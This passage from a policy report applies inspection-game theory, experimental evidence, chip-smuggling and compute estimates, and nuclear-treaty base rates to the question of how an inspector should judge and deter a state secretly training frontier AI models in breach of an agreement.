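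They applied this test to 1,590 searches on Interstate 95 in Maryland between 1995 and 1999. Black drivers made up about 18 percent of motorists and 63 percent of those searched. Police found drugs on 34 percent of the black drivers they searched and 32 percent of the white drivers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate for Hispanic drivers was 11 percent, which, under the model's assumptions, is evidence of bias against them.

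The first two rates are nearly equal even though police treated the two groups very differently. But this supports the equilibrium only if success rates among all the drivers police searched match those among the drivers they only just decided to search. Anwar and Fang (2006) argue in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches* that they may not, because officers see clues after they stop a car, such as a smell or a nervous driver, and search when the clues are strong enough.

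Suppose officers search any driver who seems at least 20 percent likely to be carrying contraband. In one group, half of the searched drivers have a 20 percent chance of carrying it and half have an 80 percent chance, so 50 percent of searches succeed. In another group, the chances are 20 and 40 percent, again split evenly, so 30 percent succeed. The success rates differ even though the officers use the same standard for both groups. Success rates could also be equal when the standards differ.

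Knowles and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that drivers respond to how police search. If police always searched drivers of a certain appearance, those drivers would stop carrying drugs, so no type of driver could remain unusually likely to be guilty. This reasoning works for clues a driver knows about when deciding whether to carry drugs, such as the car's age, but not for a smell that exists only because the drugs are already there.

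Anwar and Fang instead compared officers of different races in the Florida Highway Patrol. They rejected the assumption that all officers search the same way, but did not find that officers of one race were more prejudiced than those of another. Their test can't detect a prejudice that all officers share.

In their reply, *Generalising the Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement* (2006), Persico and Todd showed that the original test still works when officers differ in prejudice and search costs, and when drivers can change some of the characteristics that police notice. Data from Wichita, Kansas, were again consistent with police maximizing successful searches. The reply is more convincing about differences between officers than about clues that appear only if the driver is guilty.

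Dharmapala and Ross (2004), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches: Additional Theory and Evidence*, had also noted that police may never see many of the drivers who carry drugs. If some drivers wouldn't be deterred even if police searched every car they saw, those drivers will always carry drugs, and nothing then makes search success rates equal. The same is true of a state that hides its work where inspectors seldom look.

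*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) later estimated the standard of suspicion directly. Using 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, it found that police searched black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers. The result doesn't overturn the Maryland figures, which come from a different police force, but it does show that success rates alone are a weak test of equilibrium. None of these studies observed how many unsearched drivers carried drugs, which is the violation rate the theory is about.

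### Experiments with a single decision

Experiments in which people decide once are especially relevant, because a government considering a secret AI programme won't face the same choice 30 times. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports one with 675 participants in groups of three. One participant could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another chose the chance of detection, from 25 to 85 percent, with higher chances costing more. A taker who was detected lost the 1,500 points and paid a further penalty of between 100 and 1,900 points.

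In one version the third participant set the penalty, in another the enforcer did, and in another a computer drew it at random. The potential taker saw the penalty but not the chance of detection. The enforcer chose the chance of detection after learning the penalty, so this isn't the standard simultaneous game.

When a person had chosen the penalty, enforcers chose more detection at higher penalties, the opposite of what Tsebelis would predict. They showed no such pattern when the computer had drawn the penalty. The finding is limited because people chose a penalty above 700 points in only 27 of 151 groups. Enforcers also earned nothing for catching anyone, so a selfish one would always have picked the cheapest option. Those who paid for more detection were presumably acting on principle or out of a sense of duty. An inspectorate with a mission might do the same, and its staff may see a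 harsh penalty as a sign that their superiors take violations seriously.

Potential takers did not anticipate this. They reported the chance of detection they expected at each penalty and could earn money for a correct answer. About a third expected more detection at higher penalties and another third expected less, so the average expectation hardly changed with the penalty. They still took less often when penalties were high. In the version where the third person set the penalty, a participant who expected a low chance of detection would, by the study's estimates, take about 74 percent of the time at the lowest penalty and 32 to 39 percent at the two highest.

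In Baumann and Friehe's experiment, reported in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (2015), the decision to violate depended strongly on the expected chance of punishment but not on the size of the punishment. Uninvolved punishers were more willing to punish when the evidence was better, but the size of the penalty and the harm done did not affect their decisions. In the alarm model, by contrast, an inspector with more to lose from a hidden violation should accept weaker evidence. Because these punishers had nothing to lose themselves, the experiment tests how people think punishment ought to work more than how a threatened government would behave.

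Theorists are also revising the model's account of how players reach equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) starts from Rauhut's version of the game and replaces perfectly rational players with evolving populations. It contains no new behavioural data, and a single government cannot reach equilibrium through population evolution, just as it cannot play 30 practice rounds.

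### What carries over to one government

The Leipzig data give some indication of how people play without practice. In the first 15 periods, before anyone had experienced the other penalty, the midpoint of the observed range for theft was 12 points lower under the high penalty than under the low one, while the gap for inspections was 3 points. In the last 15 periods, the gaps were about 28 points for theft and 24 for inspections. Having seen both penalties may have exaggerated the later gaps. But if inspectors need experience before they inspect less under a high penalty, the claim that penalties have no effect on cheating is weakest for a new agreement, where neither side has a record to learn from.

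Governments may come closer to the game-theoretic prediction than students do, because they have staff, time and far more at stake. They also decide in groups, and *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012), a review of experiments, found that groups usually come closer to the prediction than individuals do. But governments' payoffs are harder to know. The experimenter in Leipzig fixed the payoffs in points, whereas no one can look up what a secret AI model is worth to a rival or how much the rival's leaders would mind being caught.

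The monkeys and students also received frequent feedback, from which they could learn much of what the theory assumes players work out by reasoning. A government that starts a secret project may wait years to learn whether anyone has noticed, and its rival may never learn how often the government cheated. Experiments therefore give little support for using a figure such as 1/30 as the chance that a particular state is violating an agreement.

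The experiments do support considering the inspector's payoffs when estimating the probability of cheating. In Rauhut's later experiment and in every group that Dorris and Glimcher tested, violations responded to the inspector's incentives even though the potential violator's payoffs stayed the same. An analyst who hears that inspections have become cheaper should lower the estimate, provided the suspected state knows about the change and the analyst thinks it can be deterred. The analyst should also raise the estimate on learning that the state has more to gain from cheating, although this gain doesn't affect the probability of cheating in the Nash equilibrium. How far to adjust the estimate in either case is a matter of judgement, since the experiments closest to a single decision give conflicting results even on whether the size of a penalty matters.

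## What is known about the chance of secret frontier training

As of December 2026, no binding international limit on frontier training is in force, so no state can be cheating on one. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the largest models assess their risks, and American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips, but neither caps what a state may train. In August, Daley wrote for people still designing such limits. In late November, Shih and colleagues wrote that finding arrangements acceptable to both China and the United States would take more research, testing and contact with public authorities.

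Nobody knows what terms an agreement would have, so any probability of cheating on it is a guess. The violation probability q is the chance that a state would try to cheat. It is easy to confuse with the amount of computing power a state could hide or the chance that others would find a hidden programme. Researchers have studied hidden computing power in detail and discovery to some extent, but they have published very little on q.

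### How much computing power a state could hide

The most detailed estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and audit each other's data centres. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him.

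The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese diversion effort could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power by the start of the deal (80 percent interval). The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently and that China starts only a year before the deal. A longer head start would presumably let China hide more. The estimate covers only what China could acquire "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation", so American officials might still have a lot of ambiguous evidence. It also does not account for the chance that someone finds the chips later.

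The range is narrow because the chip industry is concentrated. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, only a few companies design advanced AI chips, only a few factories make them, and most of the chips end up in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Auditors could trace most of the rest through customer records. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and wrote part of the plan, reports that the team expects to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

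Alexander then applies that percentage to China's own chips, which understates the problem. In the scenario, China holds about 8 percent of the world's AI computing power before the deal, according to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought. A hidden stock of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world total would therefore be about 1 to 18 percent of China's holdings.

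What a state could do with this stock depends on how much a chip shortage slows research. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter speaking for the modelling team says a secret project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading laboratories had before the deal. If the same relationship holds at that scale, the secret project would need about 14 years to make the progress a leading laboratory would have made in one year, with a range of 6 to 22 years across the interval.

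The team admits that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. Readers have pressed it hardest on algorithms, because a secret project with few chips could catch up if it found or copied a much more efficient training method. The team replies that this is why the plan limits progress in algorithms and relies on adding chips, which don't leak. It also thinks sudden, large gains in efficiency are rare. That may be right about the past, but Alexander concedes that no such deal could work once a university's hardware was enough to train a dangerous model.

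Spreading a training run over ordinary devices is a less promising way to hide it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralized training run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that a frontier run on phones and personal computers would need 5 to 10 percent of all such devices in the world.

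### What chip smuggling shows

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The 90 percent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and the median is about a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for doubtful cases and undetected smuggling to get a median of about 530,000. Second, it estimated how many dealers sell banned chips inside China and how many chips each one handles, which gave about 700,000. The final figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the one based on allegations.

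The adjustment for unnoticed smuggling matters most. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have detected about 25 percent of smuggled chips, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If they have detected 100,000 chips, the total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at a rate of 10 percent. Epoch AI says it can't tell from the evidence which rate is closer to the truth.

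Shipping records are of limited help because they can reveal a route without showing how much travels along it. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or about 0.5% of the $2.5 billion that American prosecutors allege in a single case involving employees of the server maker Supermicro.

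Chip smuggling is weak evidence about whether China would cheat on a treaty. The smugglers broke American rules that China never accepted, and selling the chips inside China is legal. Many of the known deals went through commercial brokers. Epoch AI's estimate doesn't depend on whether the Chinese government organised any of the deals or how the buyers used the chips.

Chip smuggling is better evidence about how difficult the first inventory under an agreement would be. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes China's total computing power as an unanswered question, and the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is more than five times the bottom. Smugglers have moved a larger share of the world's computing power than the top of Plan A's range. That range is based on the assumption that the United States would enforce its policies much better than it has enforced export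 controls. If it didn't, 1.4 percent could be too low. However, smuggled chips in ordinary commercial data centres may be fairly easy to find once auditors can go inside.

### How likely others are to find it

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat finding hidden data centres and checking known ones as separate tasks. At a known site, inspectors could use security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, or sensors that record power use. Most of this equipment needs more development before it could withstand a determined state. Even perfect sensors at every declared site would provide no information about a building that the state had not declared.

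The search for hidden sites would rely heavily on people. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies, supplemented by satellite images, financial audits and information from companies that supply data centres. They consider it unclear how well whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work would perform. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. They are still optimistic overall, because they think states could eventually become confident of compliance if the technical work succeeds.

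Daley points out that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could require operators to hand over logs once inspectors have identified a site. A real agreement would also need help from other countries that host chips or sell cloud computing, because a state could train its model abroad. Shih and colleagues discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say the available mechanisms vary in maturity. A technical proof could show what a declared chip had done, but it would not rule out the existence of undeclared chips.

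Accounting for every chip would come closest to proving that there is no secret training. If factory records show 100 million chips and inspectors locate 98.5 million, a secret project can have no more than the remaining 1.5 million, provided the records are complete. Some of those chips will have broken, and clerks will have miscounted others, so a small gap is as ambiguous as a small shortfall of plutonium at a nuclear plant.

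The Plan A team's only overall estimate, in a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is that a covert project would have about a 10 percent chance of building AI at the level of top human experts, undetected, before 2040. The other 90 percent includes projects that stay hidden but make too little progress, so it isn't the chance of detection. The estimate also assumes that the project exists, so it doesn't measure the probability that China would cheat. The same comment puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040 at about 50 percent.

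A secret project with fewer chips needs more time, so it runs a greater risk of being discovered before it finishes. Suppose, for illustration, that others have a 10 percent chance each year of finding the project. Their chance of finding it before it finishes would be 47 percent if it takes 6 years, 77 percent if it takes 14 years, and 90 percent if it takes 22 years. A state could finish sooner by hiding more chips, but a larger site would probably be easier to find.

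A government could also break the agreement suddenly, using data centres it has openly declared. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought calculates that an intelligence explosion would run about 25 times faster in 2033 and 600 times faster in 2040. Progress that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so an inspector who needed several days to notice might be too late. The time available to respond shrinks in a similar way in Gan's model of a pause.

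### How likely a state is to try

According to Alexander, Plan A assumes that each side will cheat as much as it can and aims for a deal that is worthwhile anyway. This worst-case rule is a sensible way to design an agreement between rivals, but it doesn't estimate the probability that China would cheat, so an inspector can't use it as a prior.

The AI Futures Project argues that cheating would be unattractive. In a passage quoted by a commenter on its blog, it gives a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of staying hidden and advancing quickly enough to win, and concludes that the project "would not be worth taking in the first place". That conclusion requires an assumption about the stakes. If others catch and punish every project that fails, a 10 percent chance of success is worth taking when victory is worth more than nine times what the state would lose by getting caught. If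 they catch only half of the failures, and the rest do the state little harm, the required ratio falls to 4.5. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might easily value victory that highly.

Signing the deal would slow America whether or not China cheated. The reader who quoted the passage objects that China might run a covert project because slowing America is a goal in itself, but that goal would be a better reason to doubt China's motives for signing than to expect a secret project.

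The penalty may also be less certain than the plan requires. Each side would keep its data centres where the other could destroy them, and the other is supposed to do so after a violation. Forethought doubts that a government would do this, because the rival would destroy that government's data centres in return. A state that shared this doubt would have more reason to cheat, as in the running example when the inspector doesn't always impose the penalty.

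Evidence about whether China is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mixed. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the economy and are not trying to build AGI. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025) describes AGI as a top priority of the Communist Party's planners. If Chan is right, China has less to gain from secretly training a frontier model. But even if Johnson is right, a government that badly wants AGI might refuse to sign a limit rather than sign one and cheat.

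Willingness could also change after a state signs. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken an obligation, but not why it should keep accepting the agreement as its leaders, technology and relative power change. Daley argues that two countries may both welcome advance warning of each other's training runs if neither expects a small lead to last, but that the leading country has little reason to accept monitoring if a large lead would bring a lasting monopoly. It would presumably also have more reason to evade any monitoring it had already accepted.

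### A base rate from nuclear cheating

There is no record of AI agreements to count, so an analyst might start from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. About 186 states have joined it as countries without nuclear weapons, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has found six of them in breach of their safeguards obligations: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. That is about 3 percent, which happens to be close to the 1/30 in the running example.

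Many of the 186 members could never have built a bomb. Roughly half have so little nuclear material that the agency applies simplified safeguards to them, and excluding that half raises the share of violators to about 7 percent. Perhaps 20 members have at some time explored getting nuclear weapons, though historians' lists differ, and the six violators are around 30 percent of that group.

None of these groups includes a state like the United States or China, because the treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did bind great powers. The Soviet Union, which sponsored it with the United States and Britain, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme into one of the largest in history.

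| Reference class | Known violators | Approximate size of class | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons | 6 | 186 | 3% |
| Those with more than small amounts of nuclear material | 6 | 85 | 7% |
| Those that have explored getting nuclear weapons | 6 | 20 | 30% |
| Sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention | 1 | 3 | 33% |

The 30 percent figure is partly circular, because historians know that some of these states explored nuclear weapons only through the exposure of their secret programmes. The 33 percent figure rests on one case, under a treaty that had no inspections. Neither is a good prior for an AI agreement. The 3 percent figure is also hard to defend, because it gives China the same chance of cheating as Fiji.

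The estimate depends as much on the period as on the class. The shares in the table cover decades, while an inspector usually wants to know whether a state is cheating now. Members without nuclear weapons have spent about 8,000 state-years (one state for one year) in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The six violators hid forbidden work for roughly 80 of those, by a generous reading of uncertain dates. A randomly chosen member therefore had about a 1 percent chance of cheating at a given moment, and less than a 0.1 percent chance of starting to cheat in a given year.

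The number of violators is uncertain too. South Korea and Egypt also failed to declare some nuclear experiments, but the agency's board did not find them in breach. Including them raises the 3 percent figure to about 4 percent. If half of all secret programmes have never been discovered, the original figure doubles to about 6 percent.

Inspectors were mainly responsible for only one of the six discoveries. In 1992 their samples showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Iraq's programme came to light after the country lost the 1991 war, and Romania's new government reported what the old one had done. An exiled opposition group publicised Iran's secret sites in 2002, Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States, and Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. Baker and colleagues emphasise the role of whistleblowers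 and intelligence agencies in finding undeclared sites, and this record supports that emphasis.

The historical base rate of cheating also depends on the inspections and penalties of its time. Until the 1990s, nuclear inspectors mostly checked what states had declared, so a government with a secret site had little to fear from them. Fewer than six states might have cheated under stronger inspections, and more might have under weaker ones. An analyst who applies the rate to AI is therefore assuming that a future agreement would deter cheating about as well as past ones did.

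## The treatments compared on one suspected programme

Suppose an inspector suspects one state of secretly training a forbidden model and must set a policy for the coming year. How well each rule performs depends on how that state makes decisions, which the inspector doesn't know. The losses in the tables below are this report's own calculations, based on the illustrative payoffs of the running example.

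### Whether to inspect

The rival could be one of three types. The first learns the inspector's policy and violates only if it would benefit. The other two ignore the policy and violate with fixed probabilities of 10 percent and 1 percent, perhaps because a faction inside the government makes the decision.

| Rule | Inspection probability | Loss, strategic rival that observes the policy | Loss, fixed 10% chance of violation | Loss, fixed 1% chance of violation |
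|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with a 1% prior | 0% | 50.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| Bayesian with a 10% prior | 100% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| Simultaneous equilibrium | 40% | 1.67 | 4.20 | 0.78 |
| Commitment | just over 40% | 0.40 | 4.20 | 0.78 |
| Minimax loss | 100% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.20 |
| Minimax regret | 97% | 0.97 | 3.07 | 1.18 |

Never inspecting is the best policy against a rival with a fixed 1 percent chance of violating, but its loss is only 0.7 lower than that of inspecting every time. Against a strategic rival, its loss is 49 higher. The inspector should therefore prefer constant inspection to none if it sees more than about a 1.4 percent chance that the rival is strategic and watching. Inspecting just over 40 percent of the time beats never inspecting if that chance is above about 0.6 percent. So an official who puts the probability of cheating at 1 percent can justify ending inspections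 only if they are also more than 99 percent sure that the rival wouldn't respond.

The equilibrium loss of 1.67 depends on an indifferent rival violating only one time in 30. If the rival violated every time, the inspector would lose 38.4. The inspector can remove this danger by announcing a slightly higher inspection rate.

The strategic rival's column also assumes that the rival knows the policy. Games in which one side commits first are called Stackelberg games, and guards at Los Angeles International Airport have used ARMOR, a program based on them. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) considers a defender who isn't sure whether the attacker can observe its strategy. In a broad class of such games, the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy when neither side can observe the other's strategy, so the defender can use it in both cases. Similarly, both calculations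 in the running example give an inspection rate of about 40 percent.

However, a rival that hasn't learned the policy may misjudge it. Suppose such a rival violates 10 percent of the time. If there is at least a two-thirds chance that the rival has learned the policy, the inspector should keep the inspection rate just above 40 percent. If the chance is lower, the remaining probability of a violation exceeds 1/30 and the inspector should inspect every time. Publishing the inspection rate, and making sure the rival's leaders have read it, can therefore replace many inspections.

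### Whether to act on an alarm

Suppose the free sensor raises an alarm, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18. As before, a drastic response is worthwhile only if the probability of a violation is above 80 percent.

Prior probabilities of guilt of 1, 10 and 30 percent become posteriors of 15, 67 and 89 percent, so only the inspector who started at 30 percent should act. The inspector who started at 10 percent now thinks the state is probably guilty but does not act, because acting against an innocent state would bring a loss of 160.

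| Rule | Share of alarms acted on | Loss, strategic rival that observes the policy | Loss, fixed 1% | Loss, fixed 10% | Loss, fixed 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with a 1% or 10% prior | 0% | 50.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Bayesian with a 30% prior | 100% | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Simultaneous equilibrium | 34% | 9.1 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 13.2 |
| Commitment | just over 34% | 2.7 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 13.2 |
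| Minimax regret | 91% | 7.3 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 10.3 |

Caution increases the inspector's loss much more when deciding whether to act on an alarm than when deciding whether to inspect. Under minimax regret, the inspector acts on far more alarms than deterrence requires. Against a strategic rival, the extra responses only add wrongful accusations, raising the loss from 2.7 to 7.3. Against a rival with a fixed 1 percent chance of violating, the loss under minimax regret is almost 15 times the loss from ignoring every alarm.

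A less drastic response, visiting after every alarm, does better than all of these. If a visit still finds 75 percent of violations, a violator faces a 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5 percent chance of detection, more than twice the 30 percent needed for deterrence. A strategic rival therefore complies, and the inspector's only losses come from visits after false alarms, averaging 0.05. Against rivals with fixed violation probabilities of 1, 10 and 30 percent, the losses are about 0.3, 2.4 and 7.2, lower than any in the table. Inspectors with any of the three priors would also agree to the visit, since even a 15 percent posterior is far above the break-even point of 1/30.

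This works only if the inspector knows where to go. A suspicious purchase of chips might suggest a secret project without showing where it is. If a visit would find fewer than one in three violations, visiting after every alarm would no longer deter the state, and the inspector would again have to choose between a drastic response and none.

### A combined rule

The tables suggest using the treatments together. The state's payoffs determine the minimum inspection rate, which must be high enough that a strategic state doesn't gain by cheating. The inspector also has to guard against committed violators, whose share it can't estimate well, and it can use minimax regret to decide how far above that minimum to inspect.

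Suppose the analysts agree only that the share of committed violators, m, is somewhere from 0 to 20 percent, and that every other state is strategic. With an inspection probability p of just over 0.40 or more, strategic states comply and the expected loss is 50m + p(1 − 30m). An inspector who knew that m was 0 would choose 0.40, so any higher rate has a regret of p − 0.40. An inspector who knew that m was 20 percent would inspect every time, so a lower rate has a regret of 5(1 − p). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

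p − 0.40 = 5(1 − p), which gives p = 0.90

At this rate the inspector's loss is at most 0.5 more than it would have been with the right value of m.

| Highest plausible share of committed violators | Inspection rate under the combined rule | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40% | 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 80% | 0.40 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 98% | 0.58 |

Without the deterrence requirement, the same kind of regret rule led to no inspections for a range of 0 to 3 percent. The combined rule can't make that mistake if the inspector has the state's payoffs right.

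It may not have them right. In *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues studied security games in which the defender commits first and doesn't know the attacker's payoffs exactly. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes a related method. For each defence, the method finds the payoffs within a given range that would make the defender regret that choice most, then picks the defence for which that regret is smallest.

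This changes little in the running example. Suppose the state's gain from a hidden violation could be between 2 and 6, so that deterrence could require an inspection rate between 30 and 62 percent. If there were no committed violators, the inspector should announce just over 62 percent, because the regret from slightly too much inspection is at most 0.32, while the regret from too little is more than 31. With up to 20 percent committed violators, the regret rule gives 88 percent. This is well above what deterrence needs, so allowing for committed violators also gives the inspector some protection against misjudging the gain to states that can be deterred.

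The combined rule still requires someone to justify the top of the probability range. Raising it from 20 to 100 percent increases the inspection rate only from 90 to 98 percent, but lowering it from 10 to 3 percent halves the rate. Disagreement about the top of the range therefore matters least among people who all think cheating is fairly likely. If the inspector's loss from a hidden violation is 5,000 instead of 50, a range of 0 to 20 percent gives an inspection rate above 99.9 percent, so the choice of rule hardly matters for a very dangerous model.

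### When the prize is too large

All of this assumes that inspections can deter a strategic state, but the chance of detection this requires rises with the state's gain.

| Gain from a hidden violation | Chance of detection needed | Inspection rate needed if an inspection finds 75% of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 40% |
| 7 | 50% | 67% |
| 21 | 75% | 100% |
| 63 | 90% | impossible |

Once the gain is above 21, the strategic state violates whatever the inspector announces, and the ranking of the rules changes. Inspecting just over 40 percent of the time, which was the best policy against a strategic rival when the gain was lower, now loses about 38. Inspecting every time loses 21, and the minimax regret rule loses 22. Whether the gain from secret AI training is above 21 depends on what winning a race would be worth, and papers on AI agreements use very different values for that.

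Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, examine agreements built around a security processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or block forbidden uses. Their model gives each state a value of 1 for continued cooperation and U for winning an AI race without a catastrophe. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If a race carries a probability d of catastrophe, and the first state to cheat wins with probability w, cheating doesn't pay as long as

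U × (1 − d) × w < 1

With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, cooperation is stable if w is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep w well below that, because a cheater caught at once would have only about an even chance of winning.

To turn this into a detection requirement, suppose for illustration that a cheater wins 90 percent of the time if nobody notices and 50 percent if the rival notices promptly.

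| Value of winning, U | Chance of prompt detection needed, 10% risk of catastrophe | Chance of prompt detection needed, one-third risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | none | none |
| 1.5 | 40% | none |
| 2 | 86% | 38% |
| 2.5 | impossible | 75% |
| 3 | impossible | 100% |

At a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, even certain and immediate detection fails to deter cheating once winning is worth more than about 2.2 times as much as cooperation. Aarne and Petrie prefer a ratio of 1.5 or less because they expect states to care less about further gains than about keeping what they have. But they calculate that leaders who valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would value winning 2 to 10 times as much as cooperation. If even one government's leaders think that way, detection alone probably won't deter them.

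A penalty can help where faster detection can't. In this model, a cheater who gets caught faces only an even race. If it also lost some of its data centres, so that its chance of winning after prompt detection fell from 50 to 20 percent, a 65 percent chance of detection would be enough at U = 2.5 and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. The running example includes such a penalty, which is why a fairly modest inspection rate works there.

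The proposed chip checks might bring detection to these levels. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If a state slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the chance that at least one would be tested is 63 percent, and with 2,000 it is 86 percent. Detection also depends on the tests recognising a doctored device, and the sampling would not cover chips that a state had hidden before the agreement.

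The model probably understates the appeal of cheating because it values losing to a rival at 0, the same as extinction. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, most states would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by an AI. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit on w would fall from 0.74 to 0.68, and the detection needed at U = 1.5 would rise from 40 to 56 percent. The same assumption also makes retaliation look too easy, because it gives a state that discovers cheating nothing to lose by racing. A state that could survive defeat may prefer to do nothing if a race might kill everyone, as the leader does in Gan's model when a race is dangerous enough.

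### If nobody wants to win alone

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, dispute that cheating would benefit the cheater at all. They accept the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that the same assumption makes a race self-defeating. Rivals might attack to stop a project that threatened to overpower them, its builders might lose control of the system, and even a controlled system could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

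They illustrate the resulting choice with a trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table as printed fits this argument only if the second player's payoff comes first in each cell.) A state that expects its rival to hold back does better to hold back too, even without inspections. If x is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint pays when

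10x > 2x + (1 − x), or x > 1/9

So a state should comply even if it thinks there is an 88 percent chance its rival is cheating. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still support cooperation, because it mainly serves to reassure states that would like to comply.

That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2. If racing alone were worth 9, restraint would require x to be above one half, and if it were worth 10 or more, no amount of trust would be enough. The payoff is low partly because a rival might attack a state that races alone, but a rival can attack only a project it knows about. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be too large to hide. If they are wrong, a state that expects to keep its project secret has less to fear from racing alone than the table implies.

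They also give an example in which distrust leads a careful state to race. The United States believes that it would run a 10 percent risk of losing control if it built superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider a Chinese success as bad as a loss of control, they will build it themselves. If inspections could lower the chance of a Chinese success to below 10 percent, they would hold back. An inspector's estimate of the rival's behaviour can therefore determine whether the inspector's own government complies, a possibility the running example leaves out.

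The main variable in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is C, the cost of catastrophe on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. In the model, a state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers.

A simplified version shows how large C must be. Suppose that if both states pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, and that losing is worth 0. Pausing is then worth 0.5. A state that could win for certain by racing alone would get 0.85 − 0.15C, so it would race if C were below about 2.3. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit would fall to about 1.3. Leaders would therefore comply in both cases if they considered the end of civilisation three times as bad as victory is good, but in neither if they considered the two about equal.

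The full model also includes cases in which the two countries differ. When the leading country is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, it may pause while the country behind it races for a small chance of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. This possibility suggests that an inspector should be more suspicious of a country that is behind, other things being equal, and shouldn't infer that country's intentions from the leader's restraint.

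### When detection is too slow

The running example leaves out when a violation is found, which matters because a secret training run can succeed first. Suppose that, as in Gan's model, findings arrive at random and count only if they come before the programme succeeds. The more a state gains from success, the faster detection must be to deter it. A state with a gain of 3 is deterred if the average time to a finding is at most 2.8 times as long as the programme needs. The limit falls to 0.72 times for a gain of 21 and 0.43 times for a gain of 63. For a programme that needs a year, these limits are about 34, 9 and 5 months.

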